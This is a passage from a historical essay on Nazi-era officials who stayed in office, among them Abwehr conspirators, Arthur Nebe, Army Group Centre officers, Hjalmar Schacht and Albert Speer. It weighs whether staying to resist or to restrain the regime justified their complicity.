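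The test also applied only where the official had a duty to speak. In December 1942 the Swedish minister tried to talk to Weizsäcker about Sweden's willingness to take in Jews from Norway. Weizsäcker refused to discuss it officially and said any formal offer would fail. The judges cleared him because Sweden had no legal right to intervene, so he owed it no official duty to do anything else. He was probably right that Ribbentrop would have refused, but a man who had stayed in office to work against the regime might have been expected to try.

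## Plotting from inside: the Abwehr and the army

Weizsäcker told his judges that he had stayed in office partly to help men who meant to overthrow Hitler, and the historian Wentker also places him close to the conspirators. Many of those men held posts in the army or in the Abwehr, the military intelligence service under Admiral Wilhelm Canaris. They stayed to get rid of the regime, whereas Lösener had stayed to make its measures less harsh.

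An official who hopes to soften a decree needs superiors who will listen to him. A conspirator does not, but he needs cover, information that outsiders cannot get, and means such as troops, false papers or access to Hitler. He would lose all of these by resigning, so he has a reason to stay however bad the regime becomes, and the exit premise hardly applies to him. The balance premise becomes a gamble, because he may protect nobody for years and then, if the coup succeeds, end the war. Until then he has to do his official work well enough to avoid suspicion, which benefits the regime whether or not the coup ever happens.

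The Abwehr gave plotters unusually good cover. As Luban explains, it competed with the SS security office that ran the Gestapo, and it kept its own personnel files, which made its staff harder to investigate. But most of its staff were not conspirators, and it continued to serve the war effort.

### The coup plan of 1938 and the warnings to the Dutch

In September 1938 Hans Oster, a senior Abwehr officer, helped plan a seizure of power in Berlin, to begin when Hitler ordered an attack on Czechoslovakia. Franz Halder, who had just replaced Beck as chief of the army general staff, was to give the order to start, and General Erwin von Witzleben's troops were to occupy the government quarter. Hjalmar Schacht, the head of the central bank, was in contact with the group. Several plotters wanted to arrest Hitler and put him on trial, but Oster thought Hitler had to die. According to TracesOfWar's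 *Hans Oster*, a raiding party under Major Wilhelm Heinz intended to provoke a gunfight in the chancellery and shoot him.

The plotters told the British government that they would depose Hitler if Britain and France stood by Czechoslovakia. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, instead signed the Munich Agreement, so Germany did not launch the attack that would have prompted the coup. An article from the International Churchill Society (2015) blames Chamberlain for wasting the chance to remove Hitler. This assumes that Halder would have ordered the coup. He may have meant to, but he served Hitler as chief of staff for four more years.

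From the autumn of 1939, Oster used his post to tell Gijsbertus Sas, the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, when Germany planned to attack in the west. Citizendium's *Hans Oster* quotes him as saying that it was easier to shoot a man, or to run into machine-gun fire, than to do what he had done. Hitler kept postponing the attack, so Sas kept reporting dates on which nothing happened, and his superiors stopped believing him. Oster's last warning, on the evening before the invasion of 10 May 1940, was correct but made little difference.

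Weizsäcker's judges did not think he had been obliged to give the Soviet Union a warning of this kind. Oster accepted the risk that such a warning would get German soldiers killed, apparently hoping that a failed offensive would shorten the war.

### Thirteen people with agents' papers

The Abwehr could send agents abroad, and Hans von Dohnanyi, a lawyer who worked for Oster, used this power to rescue thirteen Berliners who were in danger because of their Jewish origins. In the autumn of 1942 he arranged for them to escape to Switzerland with papers that presented them as agents. Oster supported the plan, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Hans Oster*. The Abwehr also sent foreign currency for the refugees, which helped lead investigators to the conspirators. The Gestapo arrested Dohnanyi in April 1943, and Oster soon lost his post.

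The rescue was a mistake as a step towards a coup, because it contributed to the conspirators' loss of their main office. But Dohnanyi and Oster put the conspiracy at risk to save thirteen people, even though they mattered far more to the opposition than Weizsäcker, who had not risked an objection on behalf of 6,000.

### Moltke's objections

Helmuth James von Moltke joined the Abwehr in 1939 as a civilian adviser on international law. Historians remember him mainly for the Kreisau Circle, a secret group that planned how to rebuild Germany after Hitler. Luban is more interested in Moltke's daily work, which was to make the armed forces obey the laws of war.

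In November 1939 Moltke opposed an economic warfare measure at a meeting where twenty-five others supported it, and lost. The next morning he got his chief's backing, and two days later he won. In March 1940 he lost again in a large meeting and insisted on putting his dissent on record. An admiral agreed with him, and the next day an order arrived from Hitler with Moltke's conclusion and arguments. Moltke did not tell his wife what the dispute was about, only that many foreign women now owed him their husbands' lives. His biographers think it concerned the shooting of French prisoners. In September 1941 he helped stop a plan to respond to the death of any German soldier by sending 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths.

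In the Commando Order of October 1942, Hitler told the army to shoot captured commandos. Moltke told his superior, Admiral Bürkner, that he had to obey some commands even against an order from the Führer. Bürkner then signed the objection he had at first refused to sign, but the order remained in force.

Some of the successes were also brief. In November 1941 Moltke argued alone against twenty-four men over a decree to strip Jews abroad of German nationality, including those the regime had deported. He wrote that he had stopped it for the moment, but the government issued it on 25 November, less than three weeks later. In April 1943 he delayed the conscription of Dutch, Belgian and French workers by ten days, and was pleased to have given hundreds of thousands of people that much more time to live normally.

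Most of this comes from Moltke's letters to his wife. They are better evidence than Lösener's memoir, because Moltke wrote them at the time and had no court to persuade. But they are one man's account of meetings he believed he had won, and he could not always see what else had influenced his superiors.

### The bomb of 20 July 1944

In the summer of 1944, Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg was chief of staff of the army's home forces. The post gave him access to Hitler's briefings and a role in Valkyrie, an official plan for using troops in Germany to put down unrest. The conspirators had adapted the plan so that troops following its orders would seize Berlin for them. On 20 July Stauffenberg left a bomb under the table at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia and flew back to Berlin. The explosion killed four men but only slightly injured Hitler, and the coup had collapsed by midnight.

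A firing squad shot Stauffenberg and three others that night. Estimates usually put the number of people the regime executed over the plot at about 200. The investigators found Canaris's diaries, and in April 1945 the SS hanged him and Oster at the Flossenbürg concentration camp and killed Dohnanyi. Moltke had taken no part in the bombing. He had told friends that one should not begin something new with murder, and he had been in prison since January 1944 for warning an acquaintance about an informer. But the investigation uncovered the Kreisau Circle, and the regime executed him in January 1945.

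The plot failed completely, but it was a reasonable gamble. About as many German soldiers died in the last ten months of the war as in the nearly five years before the bomb of July 1944, so even a small chance of ending the war that summer was worth taking. It is harder to say whether that chance could justify what some of the conspirators had done before the attempt.

### Arthur Nebe

Arthur Nebe, the head of the German criminal police, was an informant for the opposition before the war. In mid-1941 he volunteered to lead an Einsatzgruppe, according to Echoes & Reflections' *Nebe, Arthur* (2018). His unit, Einsatzgruppe B, followed the German army into Belarus and had reported 30,094 killings by the end of September. Hürter's *Auf dem Weg zur Militäropposition* (2004) takes this figure from research on the unit's records.

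Nebe's friends in the opposition defended him after the war. Fabian von Schlabrendorff, the July plotter who testified at Weizsäcker's trial, wrote that Nebe had kept SS terror to a minimum. Spartacus Educational's *Arthur Nebe* mentions a later claim that he had saved thousands of Russian civilians by falsifying the number killed, which would have meant reporting killings to Berlin that never took place.

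Hürter found that Nebe concealed killings in his reports to the army. Nebe told Berlin that his men and the police had killed 1,075 people on one day in the town of Slonim, but he told the army only that they had taken part in a "large action" against Jews and others. He left 4,435 killings at Brest-Litovsk out of his note to the army. These examples do not rule out that he sometimes inflated his totals for Berlin, but they show that he hid murders from the officers who later vouched for him.

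Nebe also used his good relations with those officers to kill more freely. In July 1941 he reported that the army command had shown the "fullest understanding" for his measures. *Alte und neue Geschichtsbilder von Widerstand und Ostkrieg* (Hürter and Römer 2006) points out that the army command let his men operate closer to the front than the army and the SS had agreed. In June 1944 he recommended using prisoners from Auschwitz in experiments on drinking sea water. After the war, investigators found a film in his Berlin flat that showed an experimental gassing.

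Nebe did help the conspirators. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, he warned Oster and Dohnanyi that they would be arrested and told others in the opposition about secret conferences on the murder of the Jews. After the bomb plot failed, he helped round up the plotters for three days and then went into hiding. A former mistress betrayed him, and the Holocaust Historical Society's *Arthur Nebe* dates his execution to 2 March 1945.

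Citizendium's *Artur Nebe* includes the judgment that Nebe was a notorious example of a man "who did evil to prevent worse". The evil is well documented, but it is hard to find anything worse that he prevented. He helped the plotters mostly through his senior police position, which he held before and after his time in the east, so he did not need to command a killing unit there to help them.

### What the officers of Army Group Centre knew

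Nebe worked with the command of Army Group Centre, one of the three main German forces that invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Its chief operations officer, Henning von Tresckow, later became a leader of the plot against Hitler. He had brought several like-minded conservatives onto the staff, including Schlabrendorff and Rudolf-Christoph von Gersdorff, the intelligence officer who dealt with Nebe.

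Tresckow killed himself the day after the July bomb failed, but Gersdorff and Schlabrendorff survived, and for decades most histories followed their account. They said that Nebe had deceived them about the killings. In October 1941 they learned that the SS and local police had murdered more than 7,000 Jews at Borisov, and this removed their last doubts about acting against Hitler. One early history, *Die deutsche Militäropposition vom Sommer 1940 bis zum Frühjahr 1943* (1958), lists Gersdorff as a member of the working group that produced it.

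In 1995 the historian Christian Gerlach challenged this account, using files that few scholars of the resistance had consulted. He found reports on the shootings from the summer of 1941 with the officers' initials on them, and argued that some of the officers shared responsibility for crimes. Gersdorff oversaw the army group's secret field police, and from August 1942 to August 1943 Tresckow helped direct anti-partisan operations that killed thousands of uninvolved civilians. During that period, in March 1943, Tresckow's group put a bomb on Hitler's plane, but it did not explode. Gersdorff then tried to blow himself up beside Hitler at an exhibition in Berlin, but Hitler left too soon.

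Other historians thought Gerlach had relied too heavily on official files. Winfried Heinemann replied that trusting the files in this way was as inadequate as believing every memoir. He argued that the officers were cogs with little room for manoeuvre, and thought it mattered more to overthrow a criminal system than to remain free of guilt. Klaus Jochen Arnold added that some operations against partisans had been militarily necessary, although others were plainly murder.

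Hürter then found a more explicit report that Nebe's unit had written in July 1941. The unit had shot 408 Jews in reprisal for an attack on a police station in Vilnius in which nobody was hurt. In a camp at Minsk, it was steadily killing the Jewish men whose labour the Germans did not urgently need. Gersdorff added up the victims in the margin and got 1,330. On 20 July 1941, exactly three years before Stauffenberg's bomb, Tresckow initialled the report.

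Hürter concludes that the officers put their moral objections aside that summer because they wanted a quick victory. In late September, Tresckow sent Schlabrendorff to Berlin to find allies. Schlabrendorff visited Ulrich von Hassell and asked whether Britain would make peace with a new German government. Hassell's diary does not mention the murders until November. By then the SS was killing whole communities, including women and children, and the officers had begun to protest. Gersdorff circulated an eyewitness report on Borisov, and in December he recorded in the army group's war diary that almost all front-line officers rejected the shootings. Hürter calls this a delayed awakening of conscience, though it still came earlier than in many other German staffs.

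The historian Karl Otmar von Aretin, Tresckow's son-in-law, thought only the murders could explain the approach to Berlin, since the army was winning in September 1941. But Tresckow had helped write the invasion plan, which depended on defeating the Soviet Union within months, and he knew by then that the plan had failed.

Graml's *Massenmord und Militäropposition* defended the officers most fully. It held that conscience had been their decisive motive throughout, and that the survivors' memories deserved more trust than soldiers' wartime papers. Hürter and Römer answered that if the killings had appalled the officers in July, Gersdorff could have said so. Gersdorff instead said that they had not known. In 1959 he told prosecutors in Munich that Nebe's figures had looked like ordinary wartime shootings, and claimed that Jews had been especially active as enemy agents and criminals.

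The initials on the reports are enough to disprove Gersdorff's claim of ignorance. However, they prove only that an officer received a report, and a conspirator would have had good reason to keep his horror out of the files. In a later exchange, *Entgegnung auf Günther Gillessen* (Hürter, 2010) still maintained that the army group was no exception to the army's largely smooth cooperation with the SS.

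It is harder to say how much the officers could have prevented. Before the invasion, the army's quartermaster general told staff officers that commanders could allow or exclude SS operations according to the military situation. In August 1941 the army group's commander, Fedor von Bock, asked Nebe to limit executions near his headquarters to armed "bandits" and criminals, and Nebe agreed. Bock does not seem to have asked for the same limit elsewhere. A wider request might have failed, but the officers had more power to object than Heinemann's cogs.

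### "A little late"

Friedrich Reck-Malleczewen, a conservative aristocrat in Bavaria, had hated Hitler from the beginning and kept a secret diary. The day after the bomb, he wrote that the plotters were "a little late". He accused them of helping to make the monster, giving him whatever he wanted while things went well, and betraying him now that the regime was collapsing to give themselves an alibi. He was still sorry that they had failed. The Gestapo arrested him later that year, and he died in Dachau in February 1945. Arendt quoted his judgment of the plotters and agreed with it.

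The charge that the plotters turned against Hitler only when the war went badly, to give themselves an alibi, does not fit Oster, who wanted to kill Hitler in 1938, when Hitler was at his most successful. It fits Army Group Centre better, since Tresckow's staff looked for allies only after the army had failed to win quickly. But carrying explosives up to Hitler was more dangerous than anything they needed to do for an alibi. Whatever the plotters' motives, the delay mattered because by July 1944 the Germans had already murdered most of the Jews who died in the Holocaust.

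Reck included Moltke in his attack. Luban considers this plainly unjust because Moltke had opposed the Nazis from the start, but Reck's mistake shows a problem with secretly opposing a regime from inside. Reck followed the news closely and loathed the government, yet he took Moltke for one of its supporters. Germans who knew less and were less hostile probably drew the same conclusion when they saw someone with such a famous name serving it. Such impressions normalise a regime, and Moltke could not have corrected them without giving himself away.

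### Luban's conditions for staying

Luban thinks Lösener probably saved more people than Moltke did, but he judges Moltke far more favourably. Unlike Lösener, Moltke shared none of the regime's aims and did not draft its laws. Luban's conclusion that Moltke contributed nothing to the regime's wrongs is too generous, because Moltke worked for an intelligence service that helped Germany to fight, and he argued for international law partly on the grounds that it was good for the conduct of the war. In October 1941 he called reports that the Red Army was weaker than expected "excellent news".

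Luban is more convincing about how Moltke gained his freedom to act. Moltke had a famous name, a sympathetic chief and an office that the Gestapo could not easily search. But he also openly contradicted Hitler's orders in meetings, and superiors who had kept quiet sometimes sided with him. Lösener was much more careful about what he said.

Luban derives three conditions for staying in post from these two careers. The official must keep trying to do some good or prevent some particular harm, and if he stops, private disapproval does not justify staying. He must resist the urge to save his influence for a more important fight, the trap Thomson described in Washington. He also needs allies, or at least silent sympathisers. Without them he takes part in harm he cannot reduce, and he should leave. Luban suspects that constant objection also keeps an official's judgment sound, because it is embarrassing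 to accept a measure after arguing against it.

Halder waited too long. He had been ready to discuss a coup in 1938, but when news of the Borisov massacre reached the army high command three years later, he did not want to interfere. Tresckow's staff had many allies in the summer of 1941 but made no clear protest for about three months.

Nebe, however, could have claimed to meet all three conditions. He repeatedly took risks for the opposition, did not always wait for a better moment, and had friends in the Abwehr and the army. Luban presents his conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and Nebe's case suggests a fourth, that the official's ordinary duties must not be the crime he says he is trying to stop.

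## Helping a regime to power and then opposing it: Hjalmar Schacht

Hjalmar Schacht was in touch with the men who planned to overthrow Hitler in September 1938, but he had also financed much of the army that Hitler wanted to use that month. Unlike Lösener and Weizsäcker, who said they had restrained a government that other people had brought to power, Schacht had helped bring it to power. Judging him therefore also means deciding whether opposing a regime later makes up for helping it at the start.

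Schacht was a well-known banker who had run the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, from 1923 to 1930. In November 1932 he collected industrialists' signatures in favour of making Hitler chancellor. In February 1933, three weeks after Hitler took office, he hosted a meeting at which industrialists began raising 3 million marks for the Nazi Party. Hitler put him back in charge of the Reichsbank that March and made him economics minister in August 1934. From May 1935 he was also responsible for preparing the economy for war.

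In the 1920s Schacht used the Reichsbank's independence to put pressure on elected governments, as the historian Simon Mee shows in *In Search of the Reichsbank* (2019). But when Hitler asked how much the bank could contribute to creating jobs and rearming, Schacht replied, "Any amount, my Führer." His colleague Wilhelm Vocke remembered him saying of Hitler, "I am the brains", and "I will steer him!"

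### How the Mefo bills worked

Hitler could not pay for rearmament openly because the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's armed forces and banking law restricted the Reichsbank's lending to the state. But the bank could buy commercial bills, which are written promises by a business to pay a sum on a fixed date. Schacht therefore had a business make these promises on the state's behalf.

The business was the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft, or Mefo. Its name suggested metals research, but it did none. Five large German companies set it up, and staff from the Reichsbank and the military ran it, according to Haas, Reimer and colleagues. A firm that delivered guns worth 1 million marks, for example, drew a bill for that amount on Mefo instead of invoicing the government. Mefo accepted the bill and so became the debtor. The state guaranteed the bill, so the firm could sell it to any German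 bank for cash, and that bank could sell it on to the Reichsbank. The bills formally ran for three months, but holders could renew them for up to five years, which let the government put off paying for the guns for years.

The prosecution at Nuremberg explained, in a passage that PHDN reproduces, that the bills appeared in neither the budget nor the Reichsbank's published accounts. By April 1938, Mefo had accepted 12 billion marks' worth, or 12,000 times its capital of 1 million. The Reichsbank held about half. Banks and firms kept their spare cash in the rest, because the Reichsbank had promised to buy the bills back at any time. This kept about 6 billion marks of new money out of circulation, but only as long as the holders did not all want their cash.

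Mefo bills paid for about half of Germany's weapons purchases from 1934 to 1936, according to German History in Documents and Images. They became less important after an economic upturn raised tax revenue and made ordinary borrowing easier. History Revealed's *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament* puts the whole peacetime programme at over 60 billion marks, so the bills covered at most about a fifth of it.

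### The break over spending

By 1936 Germany had reached full employment, and Schacht wanted to slow military spending because further increases threatened to push up prices. Hermann Göring wanted Germany to produce its own synthetic raw materials whatever the cost, and that October Hitler gave Göring four years to get the economy ready for war. Schacht lost one dispute after another and resigned as economics minister in November 1937.

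He still ran the Reichsbank, and he stopped issuing Mefo bills in the spring of 1938. After he threatened to resign, the government began to repay the old bills, but only on a small scale. At the end of the year he refused the finance minister an urgent credit to pay civil servants' salaries.

On 7 January 1939 Schacht and all the other directors signed a memorandum to Hitler, whose text is in *Telegram and letter to Hitler* (Schacht, 1939). They warned that unlimited public spending was ruining the currency. The money in circulation had grown by 1.7 billion marks in the five years to March 1938 and by another 2.9 billion in the next ten months, not counting Austria and the Sudetenland, the Czech border region Germany had taken. About 3 billion marks of Mefo bills would fall due in 1939, and the government could not pay them. The directors asked for a balanced budget and control over the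 capital market.

The memorandum contains no moral objection to rearmament. The directors wrote that they had "gladly cooperated to attain the great goal" and that it was now time to stop. Vocke told the International Military Tribunal that ending rearmament was not the bank's business, so they had limited their argument to the currency. This explanation is reasonable, since Weizsäcker also used practical arguments where moral ones would have failed. Another director, Ernst Hülse, said that the Munich Agreement had convinced the directors war was coming and that Schacht had then decided they must force their own dismissal. Schacht said the same at his trial. The earliest surviving draft dates from 3 October 1938, only days after Munich, which fits their account. But on 29 November, while the memorandum was in preparation, Schacht gave a speech boasting that his credit policy had made possible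 Germany's armament and therefore its foreign policy.

Signing the memorandum still took courage. Hitler flew into a rage when he read it, and dismissed Schacht, Hülse and the bank's vice-president. Hitler (1939) was friendlier in his official *Letter to Schacht, thanking him for his service*, in which he told Schacht that his name would always be connected with the first period of rearmament. Schacht remained in the cabinet as a minister without a department until January 1943. The Gestapo arrested him on 23 July 1944, three days after the bomb plot, and he spent the rest of the war in captivity, part of it in Flossenbürg. According to another minister, Albert Speer, Hitler's old resentment of Schacht contributed as much to the arrest as any suspicion about the plot.

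### Why the tribunal acquitted him

The prosecutors at Nuremberg charged Schacht with conspiracy and crimes against peace, but not with war crimes or crimes against humanity. The judges of the International Military Tribunal called him a central figure in rearmament and held that his early measures were responsible for Germany's rapid rise as a military power.

But rearmament was not a crime in itself. To convict Schacht, the judges had to find that he had knowingly armed Germany as part of a plan to wage aggressive war. He said he had only wanted a Germany strong enough for other countries to respect, and had tried to slow rearmament once he discovered its purpose. The judges noted in his favour that Germany would not have been ready for a general European war if Hitler had followed his advice. Hitler's inner circle was openly hostile to Schacht, and he had not helped to plan any of the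 wars in the indictment. He had arranged currency matters for the takeovers of Austria and the Sudetenland, but the indictment did not treat those as aggressive wars.

The judges thought few people were better placed than Schacht to see that Germany's rearmament spending made sense only if war was the aim. But they decided his position did not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he knew this, and acquitted him on 1 October 1946.

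The standard used in the ruling on Schacht made it hard to convict anyone who had armed Germany without attending Hitler's secret conferences. Defence lawyers in a later Nuremberg trial quoted the ruling to argue that even knowing war was probable was not enough to convict, according to a passage from the Mazal Library.

### The case against the acquittal

Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, had attacked Schacht in his closing speech of 26 July, which Famous Trials reproduces. The Soviet judge, Iona Nikitchenko, wrote a dissent after the verdict. Both thought Schacht obviously knew that Hitler was planning aggressive war. Jackson pointed out that Hitler had published his aims in *Mein Kampf* and that nobody expected another country to attack Germany. In May 1936 Schacht had attended a meeting where Göring said that every measure should serve "an assured waging of war". Nikitchenko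 added that Germany was mostly building offensive weapons, such as bombers and heavy tanks, and that Schacht's deputy had planned for war in such detail that 80 million ration cards were ready.

Ration cards would be useful in a defensive war too. Nikitchenko had better evidence in two conversations that Schacht had with American diplomats. Schacht told the ambassador in 1934 that he wanted Germany to annex territory, without war if possible, but by war if the United States would stay out. The next year he told a consul that Germany would seize colonies if it could not negotiate for them. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his claim that he wanted arms only to earn respect, though they do not prove that he knew of a particular plan.

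Schacht's insistence that he had opposed Hitler's war plans also weakened his defence, because it meant admitting that he knew about them. By his own account he expected war after Munich, and the Reichsbank went on raising long-term loans for armaments throughout 1938. The judges could still acquit him because he had done his most important work earlier, and they were less sure what he had known then.

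Jackson and Nikitchenko also gave Schacht no credit for the quarrel with Göring. Jackson said the two men had disagreed about who should control the economy, but not about whether to organise it for war. Nikitchenko cited a letter that Schacht wrote to Göring three weeks before leaving the ministry, in which he said he did not think their views on economic policy could differ. He also cited the bank's later vice-president, Emil Puhl, who thought Schacht had left the Reichsbank to escape the consequences of his own risky finance. The tribunal was probably right that the disagreement was real, since Schacht wanted to spend less than Göring did. But the memorandum of 1939 supports Jackson's view that they agreed on the goal.

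Nikitchenko and Jackson were less fair about Schacht's opposition. Nikitchenko dated his first contact with the opposition to 1943, about five years too late, and Jackson said that he had never risked his own life. Yet both had evidence of how he behaved once the war had begun. A newsreel shows him stepping forward to shake Hitler's hand after the defeat of France. Early in 1940 he offered to negotiate with the United States to stop its aid to Britain. In October 1941 he wrote to his successor, Walther Funk, suggesting how Germany could exploit the occupied countries more effectively. A conspirator might have to shake Hitler's hand to avoid suspicion, but the letter is harder to explain that way, because Schacht no longer had a department and nobody had asked for his advice.

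Nikitchenko's last group of accusations concerned persecution. Schacht had signed anti-Jewish decrees as economics minister, and he told the court that the persecution had troubled his conscience, but not enough to make him break with the Nazis. In December 1935 he advised the war minister that the Gestapo should be more cautious, because its open terror was hindering rearmament. The prosecutors had not charged him with crimes against humanity, so the acquittal did not clear him of these accusations.

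### The German courts

Denazification courts could consider Schacht's whole record. One of them classed him as a main offender, the most serious category, and sentenced him to eight years in a labour camp. He appealed in June 1947, according to the archive record *Fall Dr. Hjalmar Schacht* (Landesarchiv Baden-Württemberg). He left custody in 1948, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Hjalmar Schacht*. In February 1949 the Grey River Argus reported in *Schact to Serve Eight-year Sentence* that an appeal tribunal had confirmed both the category and the sentence. Less than two weeks later the state's denazification ministry disagreed with the tribunal and lifted the sentence, according to Papers Past's *SCHACHT NOT TO SERVE SENTENCE*.

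A court in Lüneburg acquitted Schacht in 1950, when he was 73. TIME wrote that this kept his record perfect, overlooking the eight-year sentence. According to TIME, his defence was that he had opposed Hitler's rearmament programme after 1934. But on 3 May 1935 he had written to Hitler that Germany should subordinate everything else to arming quickly and on a large scale. The Nuremberg judges found that he began to call for limits only in 1936, and did so for financial reasons.

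### Whether he restrained the regime

Jackson noticed that Schacht gave incompatible answers about his influence. When prosecutors asked why he had not stopped the regime's crimes, he said he had no influence, but when they asked why he had stayed, he said he had hoped to moderate its programme. He also testified that Hitler's will alone had decided how far Germany rearmed.

Schacht did have some influence for a time. He ended the Mefo bills and got the government to repay a few of them. But it then borrowed directly from the capital market, and military spending rose from 1 per cent of national output in 1933 to 20 per cent in 1938. Schacht had counted on the bills' five-year limit to restrain spending, because the government would have to cut back when they fell due, but this had always depended on Hitler keeping his word. In *Final statement Hjalmar Schacht*, he called Hitler's refusal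 to repay the bills a fraud that he could not have foreseen.

Schacht's warnings about inflation did not frighten Hitler much either. Notes on the Crises (2024) recounts that Hitler had once told him that "the first cause of stability of our currency is the concentration camp", because the police could arrest anyone who raised prices.

Foreign observers thought of Schacht as a restraint on the regime. In January 1939 a British correspondent in Berlin called his removal the most drastic step towards a more radical regime since the purge of the army, according to Papers Past's *THE NAZI REGIME*. Hitler knew the value of that reputation and insisted on keeping him in the cabinet after 1937. On the balance premise, these were Schacht's worst years to stay, because he went on making the government look respectable long after he had lost the power to change its policy.

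### Whether Germany could have rearmed so fast without him

Jackson thought the Nazis lacked technical competence and might well have failed without specialists like Schacht. Some research on how Germany paid for rearmament makes Schacht's part look larger than the Mefo bills alone would suggest. Albrecht Ritschl, in *Deficit spending in the Nazi recovery, 1933–1938* (2002), found that government deficits did little to speed up the recovery. Military spending already exceeded spending on civilian job creation in 1934, and the regime deliberately held down private demand to make room for rearmament. Chambon (2026), in *Bombers and Bread*, gives military orders a bigger role, attributing about a third of the fall in unemployment from 1932 to 1936 to orders from the air force.

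If Ritschl is right, the regime had to keep steel, labour and foreign currency away from consumers as well as print money. Schacht ran much of the system that did this. He controlled imports as economics minister, and as head of the Reichsbank he chaired the committee that decided who could borrow on the capital market.

Other evidence suggests that someone else could have done the work. The Reichsbank had used similar bills to pay for public construction in the last years of the Weimar Republic, so Schacht was adapting a known method. According to Wikiwand's *Oeffa bills*, his predecessor, Hans Luther, had allowed only a small volume of these bills and refused to extend them to rearmament, though the article gives no source for the refusal. Hitler replaced Luther within weeks. If Schacht had refused too, Hitler would presumably have looked for someone else.

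Hitler might not have found anyone as good as Schacht. Banks and firms held 6 billion marks in bills from a company with almost no assets because they trusted the Reichsbank, and few other German bankers had Schacht's standing at home and abroad. Vocke later said that he had voted against the bills, though no minutes survive to confirm it. Germany would almost certainly still have rearmed without Schacht, but probably more slowly between 1934 and 1936, when the bills paid for half of its weapons. It is impossible to know whether that would have delayed the war.

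By 1939 Schacht was much easier to replace. Funk took over the Reichsbank at once, and a new law obliged it to follow Hitler's instructions. Schacht had refused further credit, but Germany invaded Poland that September with weapons he had already financed.

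## The expert who claimed to be apolitical: Albert Speer

Unlike Schacht, who told the judges at Nuremberg that he had tried to steer the regime, Albert Speer told them that steering it had never been his job. He presented himself as a technocrat, an official appointed for his expertise whose work lay outside politics. Speer became Hitler's architect in 1934, took charge of rebuilding Berlin in 1937, and became armaments minister in February 1942, after his predecessor Fritz Todt died in a plane crash. *Demystifying Hitler's Favorite Architect* (Seelow, 2018), a review of a recent biography, reports that he commanded about 14 million workers by the end of the war.

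### The technician's defence

The technician's defence is roughly that a government asks an expert to do work he is good at, such as designing buildings or organising factories. Other people decide what the work is for, and other offices deal with the unpleasant parts. On this account, the expert concentrates on his task and learns too late what it served.

The technician's defence is almost the opposite of claiming to have prevented worse, because the technician says he neither knew what the regime was doing nor had the power to change it. Many defendants in the Justice Case later contradicted themselves by using both defences at once. Speer largely avoided the contradiction by using them for different periods. He said he had been a technician for most of the war, but in the last months had understood where Hitler was leading Germany and had obstructed his orders to destroy its industry.

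*Die (Nicht-)Verantwortung des Technikers* (Schröder 2016) shows that Speer had begun to describe his work as unpolitical before the war ended. In the first half of 1944 he was ill for a long time and lost influence to Goebbels and to Martin Bormann, who ran the party's central office. That September he wrote to Hitler that his task was unpolitical and that nobody should judge it by party standards. He said this only of his task, and it would have been odd to tell Hitler the same about himself, because he had belonged to the party since January 1931. He may have taken the idea from an article he had shown Hitler. In it, the journalist Sebastian Haffner, writing in the *Observer* in April 1944, described Speer as a "pure technician" of a kind that would outlast the Hitlers and Himmlers.

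In court, Speer accepted "overall responsibility" for the catastrophe from 1942 onwards as a member of the government, but said he had acted as a technician and was not guilty of any particular crime. Accepting overall responsibility impressed people and put him at little risk, because no court could convict him of it. He added that a man in government naturally hears of abuses in other departments but is not obliged to look into them.

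Speer opened his testimony by saying that his ministry had been new and had a technical task, then listed nine agencies that had dealt with the forced labourers' pay, food, health and so on. Schröder points out that a man who could explain the whole system so clearly had not been lost inside it. In his closing speech, Speer blamed technology. He said Hitler's dictatorship was the first to control its own people with the telephone, the teleprinter and the radio, and that this had produced officials who took orders without criticism. That is hard to reconcile with his own account of ignoring Hitler's orders for weeks in 1945.

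### What the tribunal found

The International Military Tribunal acquitted Speer of crimes against peace, because he had taken over arms production only after all the wars had begun. It convicted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity, both on evidence about forced labour.

Speer told Fritz Sauckel, Hitler's commissioner for labour, how many workers he needed. Sauckel then seized them in the occupied countries and distributed them among industries as Speer instructed. Speer had no administrative control over Sauckel, but he knew that the workers were being forced to come. In August 1942 he attended the conference with Hitler that approved the use of force and told Sauckel to deliver another million Russians by October. In April 1943 he rejected a suggestion that Germans should fill the gaps in the coal mines. In January 1944 he was present when Hitler's headquarters set a target of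 at least 4 million more workers.

The transcript in Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer* shows Speer admitting to the prosecutor Robert Jackson that he had wanted manpower and had paid no particular attention to the law. He had not objected to bringing workers to Germany against their will, and until the autumn of 1942 he had taken some trouble to get as many as possible that way. He had recommended putting "slackers" into concentration camp factories, because after a few cases "the news will soon get around". He had also known about the deportation of 100,000 Hungarian Jews to build aircraft underground, and had not objected.

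These admissions were enough to defeat the technician's defence, at least for forced labour. Speer had known at the time that the work depended on coercion, and he had asked for more workers.

One of Speer's answers to Jackson would have better supported a claim that he had prevented something worse. In 1942 the party wanted to remove the Jews who still worked in arms factories, where they were temporarily safe from deportation. Speer said that he had got Bormann to forbid party offices to harass the firms, and that the Jews had stayed for months after Hitler personally ordered their removal that autumn. They had to leave the factories in March 1943. If his account is true, he delayed their removal by perhaps a year. But the account rests largely on his word, and he described the dispute mainly as a fight to keep skilled workers.

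In mitigation, the judges cited Speer's "blocked industries", factories in occupied countries whose workers were exempt from deportation to Germany. They thought the scheme illegal and only a small part of the labour programme, but accepted that it had kept many people in their homes. They also credited him with telling Hitler at the end of the war that it was lost, and with sabotaging the demolition orders "at considerable personal risk". They sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

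Sauckel and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who had governed the occupied Netherlands, were both hanged. The International Military Tribunal sentenced Seyss-Inquart to death even though it found that he had largely prevented the army from carrying out a scorched earth policy there. The judges did not explain why they spared Speer. Seyss-Inquart had committed a wider range of crimes, but Speer also made a far better impression in court.

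### Memoirs and interviews

German newspapers praised Speer even before the verdict. According to Schröder, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* called him a man among ghosts in June 1946 and said he had saved the lives of millions of Germans. He served his full sentence in Spandau prison in Berlin and was released in 1966. The publisher Wolf Jobst Siedler and the historian Joachim Fest helped him with his memoirs, which appeared in 1969 and were published in 17 languages. His prison diaries followed in 1975 and a book about the SS in 1981.

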